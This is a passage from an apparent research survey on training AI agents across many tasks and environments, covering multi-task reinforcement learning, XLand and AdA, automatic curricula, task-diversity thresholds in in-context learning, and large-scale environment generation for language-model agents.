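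Larger networks may make many of these methods unnecessary. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) found in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* that gradient conflicts became less frequent as they added parameters. To handle unequal rewards, they divided each task's rewards by the best total the agent had achieved on it so far, and trained the value network to predict which range a value falls in instead of the exact number. They attribute about 60% of their method's improvement to the larger value network. Performance levelled off at around 64 million parameters with one task, but was still improving beyond 250 million with many tasks. Experiments with small networks may therefore underestimate how well broad training can work.

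Forgetting is a different problem that arises when an agent learns tasks one after another. Training updates that help with a new task can undo what the network learned for an old one, and without data from the old task, nothing corrects the damage. The usual remedy is to keep including old data in training. A later section describes how forgetting also affects language-model agents.

### One network across 200 tasks

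Whether an agent trained on many tasks can match single-task agents now depends heavily on the method. Nauman and colleagues report that a standard algorithm got worse when they extended it from one task to many, while their own method matched or beat single-task agents. They used 283 tasks but trained a separate agent for each benchmark, so no agent learned more than 85.

On 20 tasks for a simulated humanoid, their multi-task agent needed half as many steps per task as the best single-task agents, and a fortieth as many updates. The reduction in updates was larger because each update trained the agent on all 20 tasks at once. In total, though, the multi-task agent had far more experience to learn from than any one single-task agent.

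The same caution applies to their most direct test of breadth. They trained agents on 3, 6 or 9 humanoid tasks, and those trained on more tasks did better both on the 3 tasks that all the agents had practiced and on 3 new ones. Each extra task also added training data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. It still shows that interference between tasks didn't cancel the benefit, at least when the tasks used the same body.

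The best-known earlier agent of this kind, TD-MPC2, learned up to 80 tasks from recordings made by specialist agents. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) describes its successor, Newt, which practises 200 tasks itself, in ten families that include walking, handling objects and arcade games. Newt takes a written instruction as its goal and plans with a learned world model. Its average normalized score of 0.438 was the highest among the multi-task agents compared. Newt still relied on specialists, because 200 single-task agents first produced the demonstrations that supplied half the data in every update.

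Newt did poorly on Atari and two other task families, often no better than an agent that only imitated the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the tasks in these families have too little in common, since many Atari games share only their controls. If they are right, adding unrelated tasks broadens the range of goals without giving the agent much it can reuse.

On 20 held-out tasks, Newt scored 0.192 before any practice, compared with 0.013 for an untrained agent. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, Newt scored 0.868, compared with 0.480 for an agent that started from scratch. Training on 200 tasks helped Newt learn new tasks much faster, but it still couldn't do most of them without practice.

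Some of its early failures had little to do with knowledge of the world. When the instruction was to push an unfamiliar object, Newt succeeded 0.3% of the time. When Hansen and colleagues replaced the object's name with "cube", a word from training, it succeeded 21% of the time. The agent could make the movement but didn't connect it with the new instruction. (For picking objects up, the same substitution lowered success from 10.5% to zero.)

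A newer result casts doubt on how much of this depends on planning. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called MR.Q on the same 200 tasks. MR.Q learns to predict the next state and reward only to improve its internal description of the situation, not to plan. It learned faster than Newt and finished at about the same level. On 28 held-out tasks, it scored 0.13 before practice and 0.62 after 200,000 steps on each, compared with 0.09 and 0.55 for Newt.

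This fits the previous section's conclusion that a competent agent need not plan with an explicit model. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also argue that multi-task training scales because the agent learns to predict. Their evidence for this is weaker, because a plain agent with no predictive training also matched or beat Newt in the four task families where they tested it. MR.Q outperformed that plain agent in three of the four.

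The balance of training goals matters as well as their number. In a simple navigation task, *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* compared agents trained on targets spread evenly in all directions with agents whose targets covered only some directions or favoured some over others. The agents trained on evenly spread targets adapted best to new targets.

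### New goals made of familiar parts

In principle, a world model should help with any goal in the same environment. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models trained on recordings of experts pursuing a single goal. In one of the four base tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The new goals include moving to a corner without touching the block and pushing the block away from the target.

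The rules stay the same, and each individual position, angle and action is within the range of the training data; only the combinations are unusual. The table shows the percentage of goals achieved by planning with four of the eight models. The first three work from images, while the last receives the exact positions of everything relevant.

| Goal | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Model given exact state |
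|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push block to target (trained) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid block | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Turn block and place it across target | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Push block away | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 81.3 |
| Insert peg (trained) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| Extract peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 16.7 |

The failures to avoid the block are striking because the task needs only simple movement. Nam and colleagues attribute them partly to the experts' habits. An expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next image correctly in training without using the agent's action. Such a model is useless for planning a route away from the block. When Nam and colleagues gave one model different actions in the same state, its predictions changed less in places where the experts almost always did the same thing.

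The model with exact positions coped well with free movement, so some of the failures must come from interpreting unfamiliar images. But it also did worse when the new goal involved handling an object. A step to the left has much the same effect anywhere in an empty room, but the effect of a push depends on where the gripper touches the block and how the block is turned, so knowing about each part separately is not enough to predict it.

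The AnyGoal results show that a model's good predictions on one goal are poor evidence of general knowledge. Each model learned from only one base task, so the results do not show that training on many goals fails to produce such knowledge. More goals should help if they make the agent take different actions in the same situation, as inserting a peg and extracting it do. Even a thousand goals would not help in this way if they all began with walking up to the block, because the agent would still act the same way during that part of the task.

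Relabelling cannot fill that gap either, because it only attaches new goals to actions the agent has already taken. An agent can learn about thousands of goals this way without trying anything new. The variety of actions the agent has taken matters more for its world model than the number of goals attached to those actions.

Nam and colleagues show that, under favourable assumptions, it is enough for training to cover the combinations of conditions that affect each part of the world, rather than every possible combination. For example, a cup's motion depends on the gripper and the cup, so a robot needs to grip cups in many ways during training, but not with every arrangement of the furniture.

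A direct test would vary the number of goals while holding the amount of experience fixed. Suitable data now exist. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) provide 65,600 recordings of varied behaviour on 210 tasks, ten of which they hold out from training.

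## Simulated worlds that generate very large numbers of tasks

People designed each of the 200 tasks that Newt practised. To give an agent millions of tasks, developers write a program that assembles them from parts. DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D playground, is the best-known early example. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how each XLand task is built from a world, a game and a set of other players.

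The world is the starting layout. A generator lays floor tiles and ramps on a grid, scatters objects in three colours and four shapes, and gives each player a gadget that either freezes an object or makes an object or player vanish for a few seconds. A 9-by-9 grid already allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

Each player has a goal made of predicates, which are statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor". The game has about 200 predicates. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. A game lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, and the agent earns a point for every step at which its goal is true. Stooke and colleagues estimate that allowing up to three options of three predicates each gives more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

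Many goals that are worded differently are equivalent. For example, "see the purple sphere or don't see it" and "hold the yellow cube or don't hold it" both reward the agent all the time. Stooke and colleagues therefore count goals by when they give reward. They measure the distance between two goals as the share of all combinations of true and false predicates in which exactly one of the goals gives reward. "Hold the sphere" and "hold the sphere while near the cube" differ in one combination out of four, so their distance is 0.25. This is a cleaner measure of disparity than comparing the wording of instructions, but it gives combinations that rarely occur in play the same weight as common ones.

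XLand's physics and controls never change, so most of its variety is what Zhang and colleagues call task scaling. The other players are an exception because their behaviour affects the results of the agent's actions. A new opponent therefore changes the environment as well as the task.

### What the XLand agent did on held-out tasks

For testing, Stooke and colleagues held out 1,678 pairs of world and game, each played with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. They trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

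The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, and the remaining tasks were impossible even for a person. One rewarded step out of 900 is enough to count, so this shows only that the agent rarely failed completely. A score relative to the best mixture of a set of reference agents is better evidence of how well it played. On this measure, the final agent scored 112% at the median and 82% at the tenth percentile. Stooke and colleagues report percentiles because an average can hide complete failure on a rare kind of task.

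In one hand-written task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation the generator never produces. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another task, it moved three cubes around for most of a minute before finding the arrangement the goal required. Stooke and colleagues caution that, in the first case, the agent may simply throw things when it is stuck. But trying things until something works is useful in almost any task, so very broad training is likely to reward it.

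### Working out a task while acting

An agent can recognise a new task as a version of one it has practised and reuse the skill, or it can learn what the task requires by trying things and remembering what happens. A robot that has opened hundreds of doors can open the next one straight away, but it has to press the buttons on an unlabelled control panel to find out what they do. The network's parameters stay fixed in both cases, and the robot keeps what it learns about the panel in its memory. Researchers call this kind of learning in-context learning.

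DeepMind extended XLand to train this ability. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes the new version, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, and an agent called AdA. The main addition is production rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a rule might replace both with a purple cube. The rules differ from task to task and can be partly or completely hidden, so AdA trains across environments as well as goals.

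During training, AdA gets between one and six trials at each task. The world resets between trials but AdA keeps its memory, so it can find out which objects combine in one trial and use that knowledge in the next. The score on the first trial reflects what the agent can do without having practised the task, and the improvement over later trials reflects what it learns from practice.

Given more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the players complained of lag. But AdA could not solve a task that people could, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, which suggests that AdA had learned to experiment mainly with the kinds of moves that were useful in training.

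Broad training alone was not enough for a network to learn to adapt. Networks that could look back over stored memories did, but an ordinary recurrent network of the same total size did not.

### Choosing tasks automatically

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to be useful for training, so the XLand system tested each candidate before using it. The agent and a control policy that moved at random each played the task ten times. The system accepted the task only if the agent seldom scored highly but reliably beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. When Stooke and colleagues removed this filter, the score at the tenth percentile fell by about 65%.

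A procedure that picks training tasks according to the agent's performance is called an automatic curriculum. Curricula differ in what they look for. Learning progress is the change in the agent's success over time, and Stooke and colleagues suggest measuring it by using an earlier version of the agent as the control policy. Regret is the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one. Suppose our household robot has five tasks, with these success rates in per cent:

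| Task | Last week | Now | Best possible | Learning progress | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a cup | 98 | 98 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Call a coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Load the dishwasher | 30 | 50 | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| Repair the boiler | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Lift the house | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A curriculum that selects tasks with middling success rates would have the robot predict coin tosses as often as it loads the dishwasher. One based on learning progress would have it practice only loading the dishwasher. One based on regret would prioritize repairing the boiler, even if the robot is nowhere near being able to do it.

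In practice nobody knows the best possible result, so a regret-based curriculum has to estimate regret. The Adaptive Agents Team tried several estimates, including some based on errors in the agent's predictions. Their system keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates and trains only on those, replacing the lowest whenever a new candidate beats it. It uses the estimate from the last trial, so a task ranks highly only if it is still hard after the agent has had time to explore. But estimates based on prediction error may bring back useless tasks that true regret would exclude, such as predicting coin tosses, which an agent keeps getting wrong however long it trains.

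AdA did much better with this regret-based curriculum than with tasks drawn uniformly from the pool. A simpler filter, which compared the agent with a policy that does nothing, also helped a great deal. The regret-based curriculum outperformed that filter, especially when the agent had many trials. Researchers have also studied regret-based selection as a remedy for agents that learn the wrong goal.

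A curriculum changes the goal distribution p(g) without anyone specifying the new distribution. In a pool of 1,000 equally likely tasks, 700 might be too hard, 250 already easy and 50 about the right difficulty. Uniform sampling would give those 50 tasks 5% of the practice, while a perfect filter would give them all of it, reducing the effective number of goals from 1,000 to 50. As the agent improves, a different 50 qualify. An easy task can also qualify again if the agent forgets how to do it.

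In XLand, the filter gradually moved training towards stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, although none of these were among its criteria. Knowing what such an agent has practised requires a record of the tasks it was given, because the generator's code shows only which tasks were possible.

*Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept system that uses the agent's performance to generate new environments of suitable difficulty. The earlier systems only chose among tasks they had generated without regard to the agent.

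### When a network stops memorising its tasks

The Adaptive Agents Team compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds times 50,000 games) with training on a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds times 500,000 games). Networks of the same size scored higher on held-out tasks after training on the larger pool. The difference was clearest at the 20th percentile and bigger for the larger of the two networks tested. The larger pool had at least ten times as many worlds and at least ten times as many games, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

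The main version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, and each trial takes at least 75 steps, so it could have attempted at most about 5% of the 25 billion tasks in the larger pool. The larger pool probably helped because the agent repeated tasks less often and had less opportunity to memorise them.

Experiments on much simpler networks show how this can happen. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict weighted sums. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The network sees a sequence of up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight numbers and their weighted sum with some noise added. It has to predict each sum from the examples before it. They varied the number of different weight lists in training and kept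 the total number of training sequences fixed.

The network could use either of two strategies. A memoriser stores all the training lists and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. The general procedure, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the examples alone and works for any list. With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new lists. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression.

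To find where the change becomes decisive, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more sequences per task. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), the extra data made the network more like the memoriser and therefore worse at new tasks. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression.

The threshold also grew slowly as the tasks became more complicated. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for lists of 8, 16 and 32 weights, while the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. Developers therefore need training tasks that cover only a tiny fraction of them.

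It is surprising that a network generalises here at all, because one that memorised the training tasks would always score at least as well on them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains this partly as a race between two methods. The network reads sequences of ten symbols, and a hidden table sets the probability that one symbol follows another. The network can identify which training table produced the sequence and recall its probabilities, or it can check what followed earlier appearances of the current symbol, which works for any table.

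With fewer than about 94 tables, the network learned to memorise first and never found the general method. Near this threshold, some networks memorised and others found the general method, even though they differed only in their random starting values. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of each table, the threshold rose tenfold.

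Above 94 tables, the network learned the general method, but below a second threshold, which Gibson and colleagues estimate at about 7,000, further training eventually made it memorise the tables instead. They attribute this second threshold to the number of tables the network can store. Below their own threshold, the networks in Raventós and colleagues' experiment behaved in much the same way: they came closest to the general procedure early in training and then moved away from it. A good result on held-out tasks halfway through training therefore does not guarantee a good result at the end.

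*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied the number of training tasks separately from how much they differed. Each task was defined by a list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow. The experiment used between 4 and 2,048 tasks and limited how far their arrows could point from a central direction, with limits from 15° to 180°. Networks trained on few tasks failed on new tasks of every kind. Networks trained on many similar tasks could handle new tasks only within the same limit. Once the limit reached about 120°, networks trained on many tasks also succeeded on tasks whose arrows pointed almost opposite to the central direction. Making the network deeper did not change that angle.

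The shift from memorising to generalising seems robust. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it for several kinds of task, including predicting draws from urns, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that it persists when the training tasks are structured.

A developer can't use these thresholds to work out how many goals an agent needs, because a list of weights is far simpler than a household chore. Raventós and colleagues point out that even for ordinary text, it is unclear what counts as one task. The dependence on network size may still carry over to agents. In their smaller networks, adding capacity raised the threshold, which fits AdA's result that the larger network gained more from the larger pool of tasks. A network that can store more tasks needs more of them before memorising stops working.

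### Many games and generated worlds

XLand's tasks all come from one generator, so even its held-out tasks resemble its training tasks. Commercial video games differ more from one another because separate studios made them. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes playing many games with one network from playing a game the network has never seen. As an example of the second, harder test, it describes a small language model that learned from scripted players in two or three browser games. On the first task of each of two new games, the model succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, compared with at most 19 and 12 for the alternatives.

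*NitroGen* (2026) applies the same idea to more than 1,000 games, using 40,000 hours of video from which the developers extracted the players' button presses. On games outside its training, the model's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. Because the comparison is with models that had no earlier training, it doesn't show how much each additional game helped.

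*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent based on the language model Gemini. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. The held-out tests included Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024.

In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories tested, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1. Its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both Minecraft and ASKA. People who knew video games but had never played these two succeeded on their first attempts about 19% of the time on a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on a sample of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team warns against comparing people directly with the agent, because people tended to run out of time while the agent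 tended to explore badly.

Only one of the ten training environments was new since SIMA 1, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar games must come from something other than the variety of games. The most likely source is what Gemini already knew, which includes a good deal about Minecraft. Game training was still necessary, because without it a Gemini model of the same size succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and a larger one on 7.0%.

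That training also lowered SIMA 2's scores by about 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test, relative to the original model. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest.

The SIMA Team also placed the agent in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a description or an image. SIMA 2 could find its way to landmarks there, although it had trained only in games and research environments. The team gave examples of this but no success rates. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026), which trains agents partly inside a learned world model, still describes general-purpose agents for diverse open worlds as largely unexplored.

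Generated worlds make it easy to train on a broad range of goals, but they are harder to control. Zhang and colleagues contrast them with worlds written as code, which are narrower but allow reliable checking. XLand's program stores the purple sphere's exact position, so it can check whether the agent is near it. A generated world provides only images, so success must be judged from those. When SIMA 2 practises by itself in a new world, Gemini proposes the tasks and scores the attempts. The developers can then change the distribution of goals by rewording Gemini's instructions.

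## Language-model agents trained in hundreds or thousands of environments

An agent that books flights or files expense claims sends text to other programs and reads their output. Its environment can therefore be a database and some functions for reading and changing it, with no simulated landscape. As in XLand, a program can check success against stored facts, such as who holds which seat. Language models can write most of the parts of these environments, and some developers now train agents in thousands of them.

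### How developers make environments in bulk

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, which are functions the agent can call. Each environment starts from a theme. The themes came from a public directory of services that language models can connect to, documentation of existing tools, and company documents specifying what a planned product should do.

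Suppose the theme is flight booking. A research agent with a search engine and a browser collects real flight-booking data from the web and stores them as files. One round of research often yields a small, simple database, so the agent repeats the search several times to enlarge it. A coding agent then writes tools, such as one that finds flights and one that books a seat, and tests for each tool. The pipeline keeps a tool if it runs and passes more than half of its tests, a lenient standard that allows a tool to fail four tests out of ten.

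The pipeline makes some tasks backwards, starting from the answer. A language model marks which tools depend on which others (for example, the agent can't look up a booking number before it has made a booking). The pipeline picks a random sequence of tools, favouring steps that depend on one another, then runs the sequence and records the result. A language model then writes a request that this sequence would satisfy, without naming any tools. The recorded result becomes the reference answer, and the agent has to work out which tools to use.

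Other tasks need loops or conditions, such as "rebook everyone whose connection is under an hour". For these, a language model writes the request and two programs, one that carries out the request and one that checks the agent's answer and the database's final state.

Finally, an agent attempts each task five times, and the pipeline keeps the task only if at least two attempts succeed. This removes many impossible tasks, but also solvable tasks that are too hard for the testing agent. The remaining tasks take more than 20 turns on average. Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong commercial model, solved most of them only once in ten attempts. The low success rate may mean the tasks are hard, but some reference answers or graders could also be wrong, which a later section discusses.

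A quicker method is to have a language model simulate the environment and make up the result of every action. Dong and colleagues argue that these results often differ from how real services behave. In their comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model that another group had trained in simulated environments scored 23.9% on BFCL, a test of tool use, while Qwen3-8B, an open model of the same size with no such training, scored 40.4%. The simulator-trained model did somewhat better than Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service conversations, scoring 31.8% against 26.2%.

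### From no environments to 1,978

Dong and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. They tested each version in four domains from outside benchmarks: managing a database, searching the web, holding conversations that need several tool calls, and serving airline customers. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with 1,978. It rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then more slowly after 500.

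The starting 18.4% matches the original Qwen3-8B's average in these domains, so the 20-point rise includes the effect of any training at all, such as learning to write tool calls in the right format. The gains between 10 and 500 environments are better evidence that variety helps, because all of those versions had trained on some environments. But Dong and colleagues don't say how many tasks each version trained on, so the versions with more environments may also have had more practice.

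The gains also differed widely between domains. The web search score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for about half of the average gain. Training also made the model worse on some tasks. On BFCL's older single-turn questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 90.2% before training to 83.3% when fully trained.

Some leading developers have reported environment counts of this size or larger. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report gives 1,827 environments for its general tasks, with between two and three tasks per environment. The LongCat report gives more than 10,000 environments in over 20 domains. These numbers are hard to compare because the developers may count environments differently. Zhang and colleagues might count many of LongCat's environments within a domain as one.

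### Separating variety from the amount of data

More environments usually bring more data, and either could explain an improvement. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, separated the two by using environments that never run out of problems. They wrote 400 small programs by hand, each of which generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. One program generates a function and differentiates it, and the model must find the original function from the derivative. The program can check an answer by differentiating it, which is much easier than solving the problem. The model has to find the answer by reasoning, without running code.

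They built nested training sets containing 1, 4, 16 and 256 of these programs. The smallest set contained only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. They trained four models on each set with the same settings and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out programs. For every model, larger training sets led to better scores on these problems.

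The models trained on the multiplication program alone lacked variety but never ran short of data, because the program can generate new problems indefinitely. This makes the experiment better evidence for breadth than the Agent-World test, although Zeng and colleagues show the results only as curves and give no figures for the gain from each enlargement.

A small reasoning model had nearly stopped improving on a collection of about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 programs raised its average score on six outside tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing with the old collection raised the score by 0.49 points, with more than three times as much computation. The new programs also adjusted their difficulty to the model, so the gap isn't due to variety alone.

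That adjustment is a simple curriculum in which each program starts at its easiest level and adds a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90% right at the current top level. Training draws on the top four levels. After 400 training steps on 256 programs, the programs' top levels ranged from 0 to 12. Zeng and colleagues then trained the same models with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every program, and the results were worse even though this range included every level the adaptive version had used. With many environments, a shared difficulty setting is bound to be wrong for some of them.

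The test with nested sets used only one set of each size, so it can't separate the effect of the number of programs from the effect of which programs were included. The sets also started with multiplication and division, which may have made the small ones look worse than randomly chosen sets would have.

The larger training sets were also more similar to the held-out programs, which include a skyscraper puzzle, a problem about sorting with two stacks, and a number game called "countdown". The set of 256 contains a different version of each, while the set of 16 contains no version of any of them. This similarity may be an advantage for a developer, because a broader training set is more likely to include something like the next task, but it is distinct from better general reasoning. The gains on the six outside tests suggest that the models' general reasoning also improved somewhat.

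In these environments, the model answers questions without using tools or acting on a changing world, so the programs resemble different kinds of goal more than different worlds. The experiment therefore comes close to varying goals alone, but it covers solving written problems rather than acting.

### What carries over between five environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, report much weaker transfer. They trained agents in one of five environments at a time and tested them in the other four. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items as in Minecraft; ALFWorld, a household described in text; and BabyAI, a simple grid world.

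A 3-billion-parameter model trained on WebShop gained 72.6 points there, but an average of only 6.3 points in the other four environments. Across all five training environments, the 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of about 51 points where it had trained and 3.3 points elsewhere, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained about 41 and 3.4 points. The table gives the larger model's scores.

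| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Some of the transfer is easy to understand. The original model tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the important details instead, and its WebShop score rose by 18.5 points.

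Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect, lowering the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, so the agent came to rely on the list and failed to produce valid actions without it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

Improvement also depended on the target environment. Nearly every agent improved on TextCraft and BabyAI, but few improved much on ALFWorld or SearchQA. Xi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to strict rules and uninformative feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, so an agent that gets the format wrong can't tell from the message how to correct it.

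They also trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 possible ordered pairs. On average, training in the second environment lowered the model's score in the first by only about two points. The largest drop was on TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. The model usually learned the second environment about as well as if it had trained only there. But after ALFWorld, it reached only 75.6 on BabyAI, compared with 88.8 without the earlier training.

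The order of training affected performance in environments the model hadn't trained in. Training on BabyAI before SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a better place to start.

Training on all five environments gave consistently strong results, whether they were mixed at random or taken in sequence. Developers who can't run every environment at once may therefore lose little by training on them in sequence, at least with a handful of environments. This may not hold for thousands, since later training would have more chances to undo what the agent learned early on.

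Training in a second environment added almost no transfer to the remaining ones, even though it also gave the agents more practice. Averaged over all 20 orders, the published scores in each of the three remaining environments rose by 3.4 points after training in one environment and by 3.8 after training in two.

This need not contradict the Agent-World results, where the marked improvements came only after the first ten environments. An agent trained in two environments can learn separate habits for each, but one trained in hundreds may do better to learn habits that work in most of them, such as reading error messages. The simpler experiments in the previous section showed a similar change once the number of tasks was large enough. For agents, this explanation remains a guess, because no experiment described here covers the range from one environment to thousands with the same model and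 the same tests.

### Combining environments instead of adding them

The gains from larger collections might come from something other than the number of environments. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) got more out of 300 existing problem generators, similar to those in RLVE, by joining them wherever the output of one could serve as the input of the next. If one environment's task is to sort a list and another's is to add up every second number, the combined task is to do both in that order.

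They presented the combinations in four ways. The model might have to carry out the steps in order, solve several unrelated problems together, work out which order of steps leads from a given input to a given output, or choose the right steps from a list that includes distractors. They compared training on these combinations with training on single environments, using the same number of problems and training steps. For a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 49.2 beforehand, the average scores on outside tests were:

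| Base environments | Used singly | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| 300 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

Increasing the number of environments from 50 to 300 added 0.2 points when the model trained on them singly and 1.1 points when it trained on combinations. Combining 50 environments worked better than using 300 singly. In a separate test on a 14-billion-parameter model, training on single environments raised the score from 48.2 to 48.8, and training on combinations raised it to 51.3.

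Chaining steps increases goal depth, so the advantage of combinations may come from depth as much as from variety. A combined problem also contains up to 12 smaller ones, so the amount of practice can differ even when the number of problems is the same.

When Xiang and colleagues varied chain length from two steps to six, the average score peaked at 51.2 with five steps and fell to 50.7 with six. Longer chains gave the model less to learn from because its attempts tended to earn more similar rewards. But the score differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

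Models trained on single environments earned higher training rewards but did worse on the outside tests, so a developer who compared only training rewards would have picked the wrong method.

### Aiming at an agent's weaknesses

A large random collection may help mainly because some of its environments happen to give the agent practice at what it does badly. If so, a developer could choose those environments deliberately. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing environments to a particular agent. In one example, a household agent must put a clean mug on a desk. If the agent succeeds only when the mug is in plain sight, the system can hide it in a drawer before the task begins. It can also block certain actions or cut short what the agent sees. The original grader still checks whether the mug has reached the desk.

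A language model chooses the changes. It studies recordings of the agent's successes and failures, describes a weakness, and writes a change. It then runs the agent again and keeps the change only if the task is still solvable and exposes the weakness. For example, one agent submitted software repairs without testing them, so the system rejected every submission until the agent had run the tests.

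In most of these experiments, the model's parameters stayed fixed, but the agent could consult short written advice drawn from its earlier experience in each environment. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, the agent solved 47.7% of tasks without advice. With advice from 300 environments, it solved 54.8% if the environments had been modified for it, 52.1% if they were the originals, and 50.4% if another system had generated them. At 300 environments, performance was still improving with the modified ones but had levelled off with the other two kinds.

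The budgets were equal in the number of environments but not necessarily in computation, because the system also ran the agent to find its weaknesses and check each modification. The benefit was less consistent when Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of written advice. Training in modified environments raised the success rate on familiar kinds of ALFWorld task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but the rate on unfamiliar kinds fell slightly, from 89.6% to 88.8%.

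Agent-World includes a similar step, also using reinforcement learning. After the main training, a diagnostic agent finds environments where the model does badly and generates new tasks in them. Two rounds of this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the database test from 29.5% to 38.1%, with most of the gain in the first round. The extra rounds also added training, and Dong and colleagues don't compare them with an equal amount of untargeted training.

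### One detailed environment

*Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026) instead trained a model, GLM 4.6, in one detailed simulation of a company's customer support. Experts designed the tasks and wrote the grading criteria. After one pass through the training tasks, the model's pass rate on held-out tasks in the same simulation rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 4.5% on BFCL's questions about making several tool calls at once, and 7.4% on the retail section of τ²-Bench.

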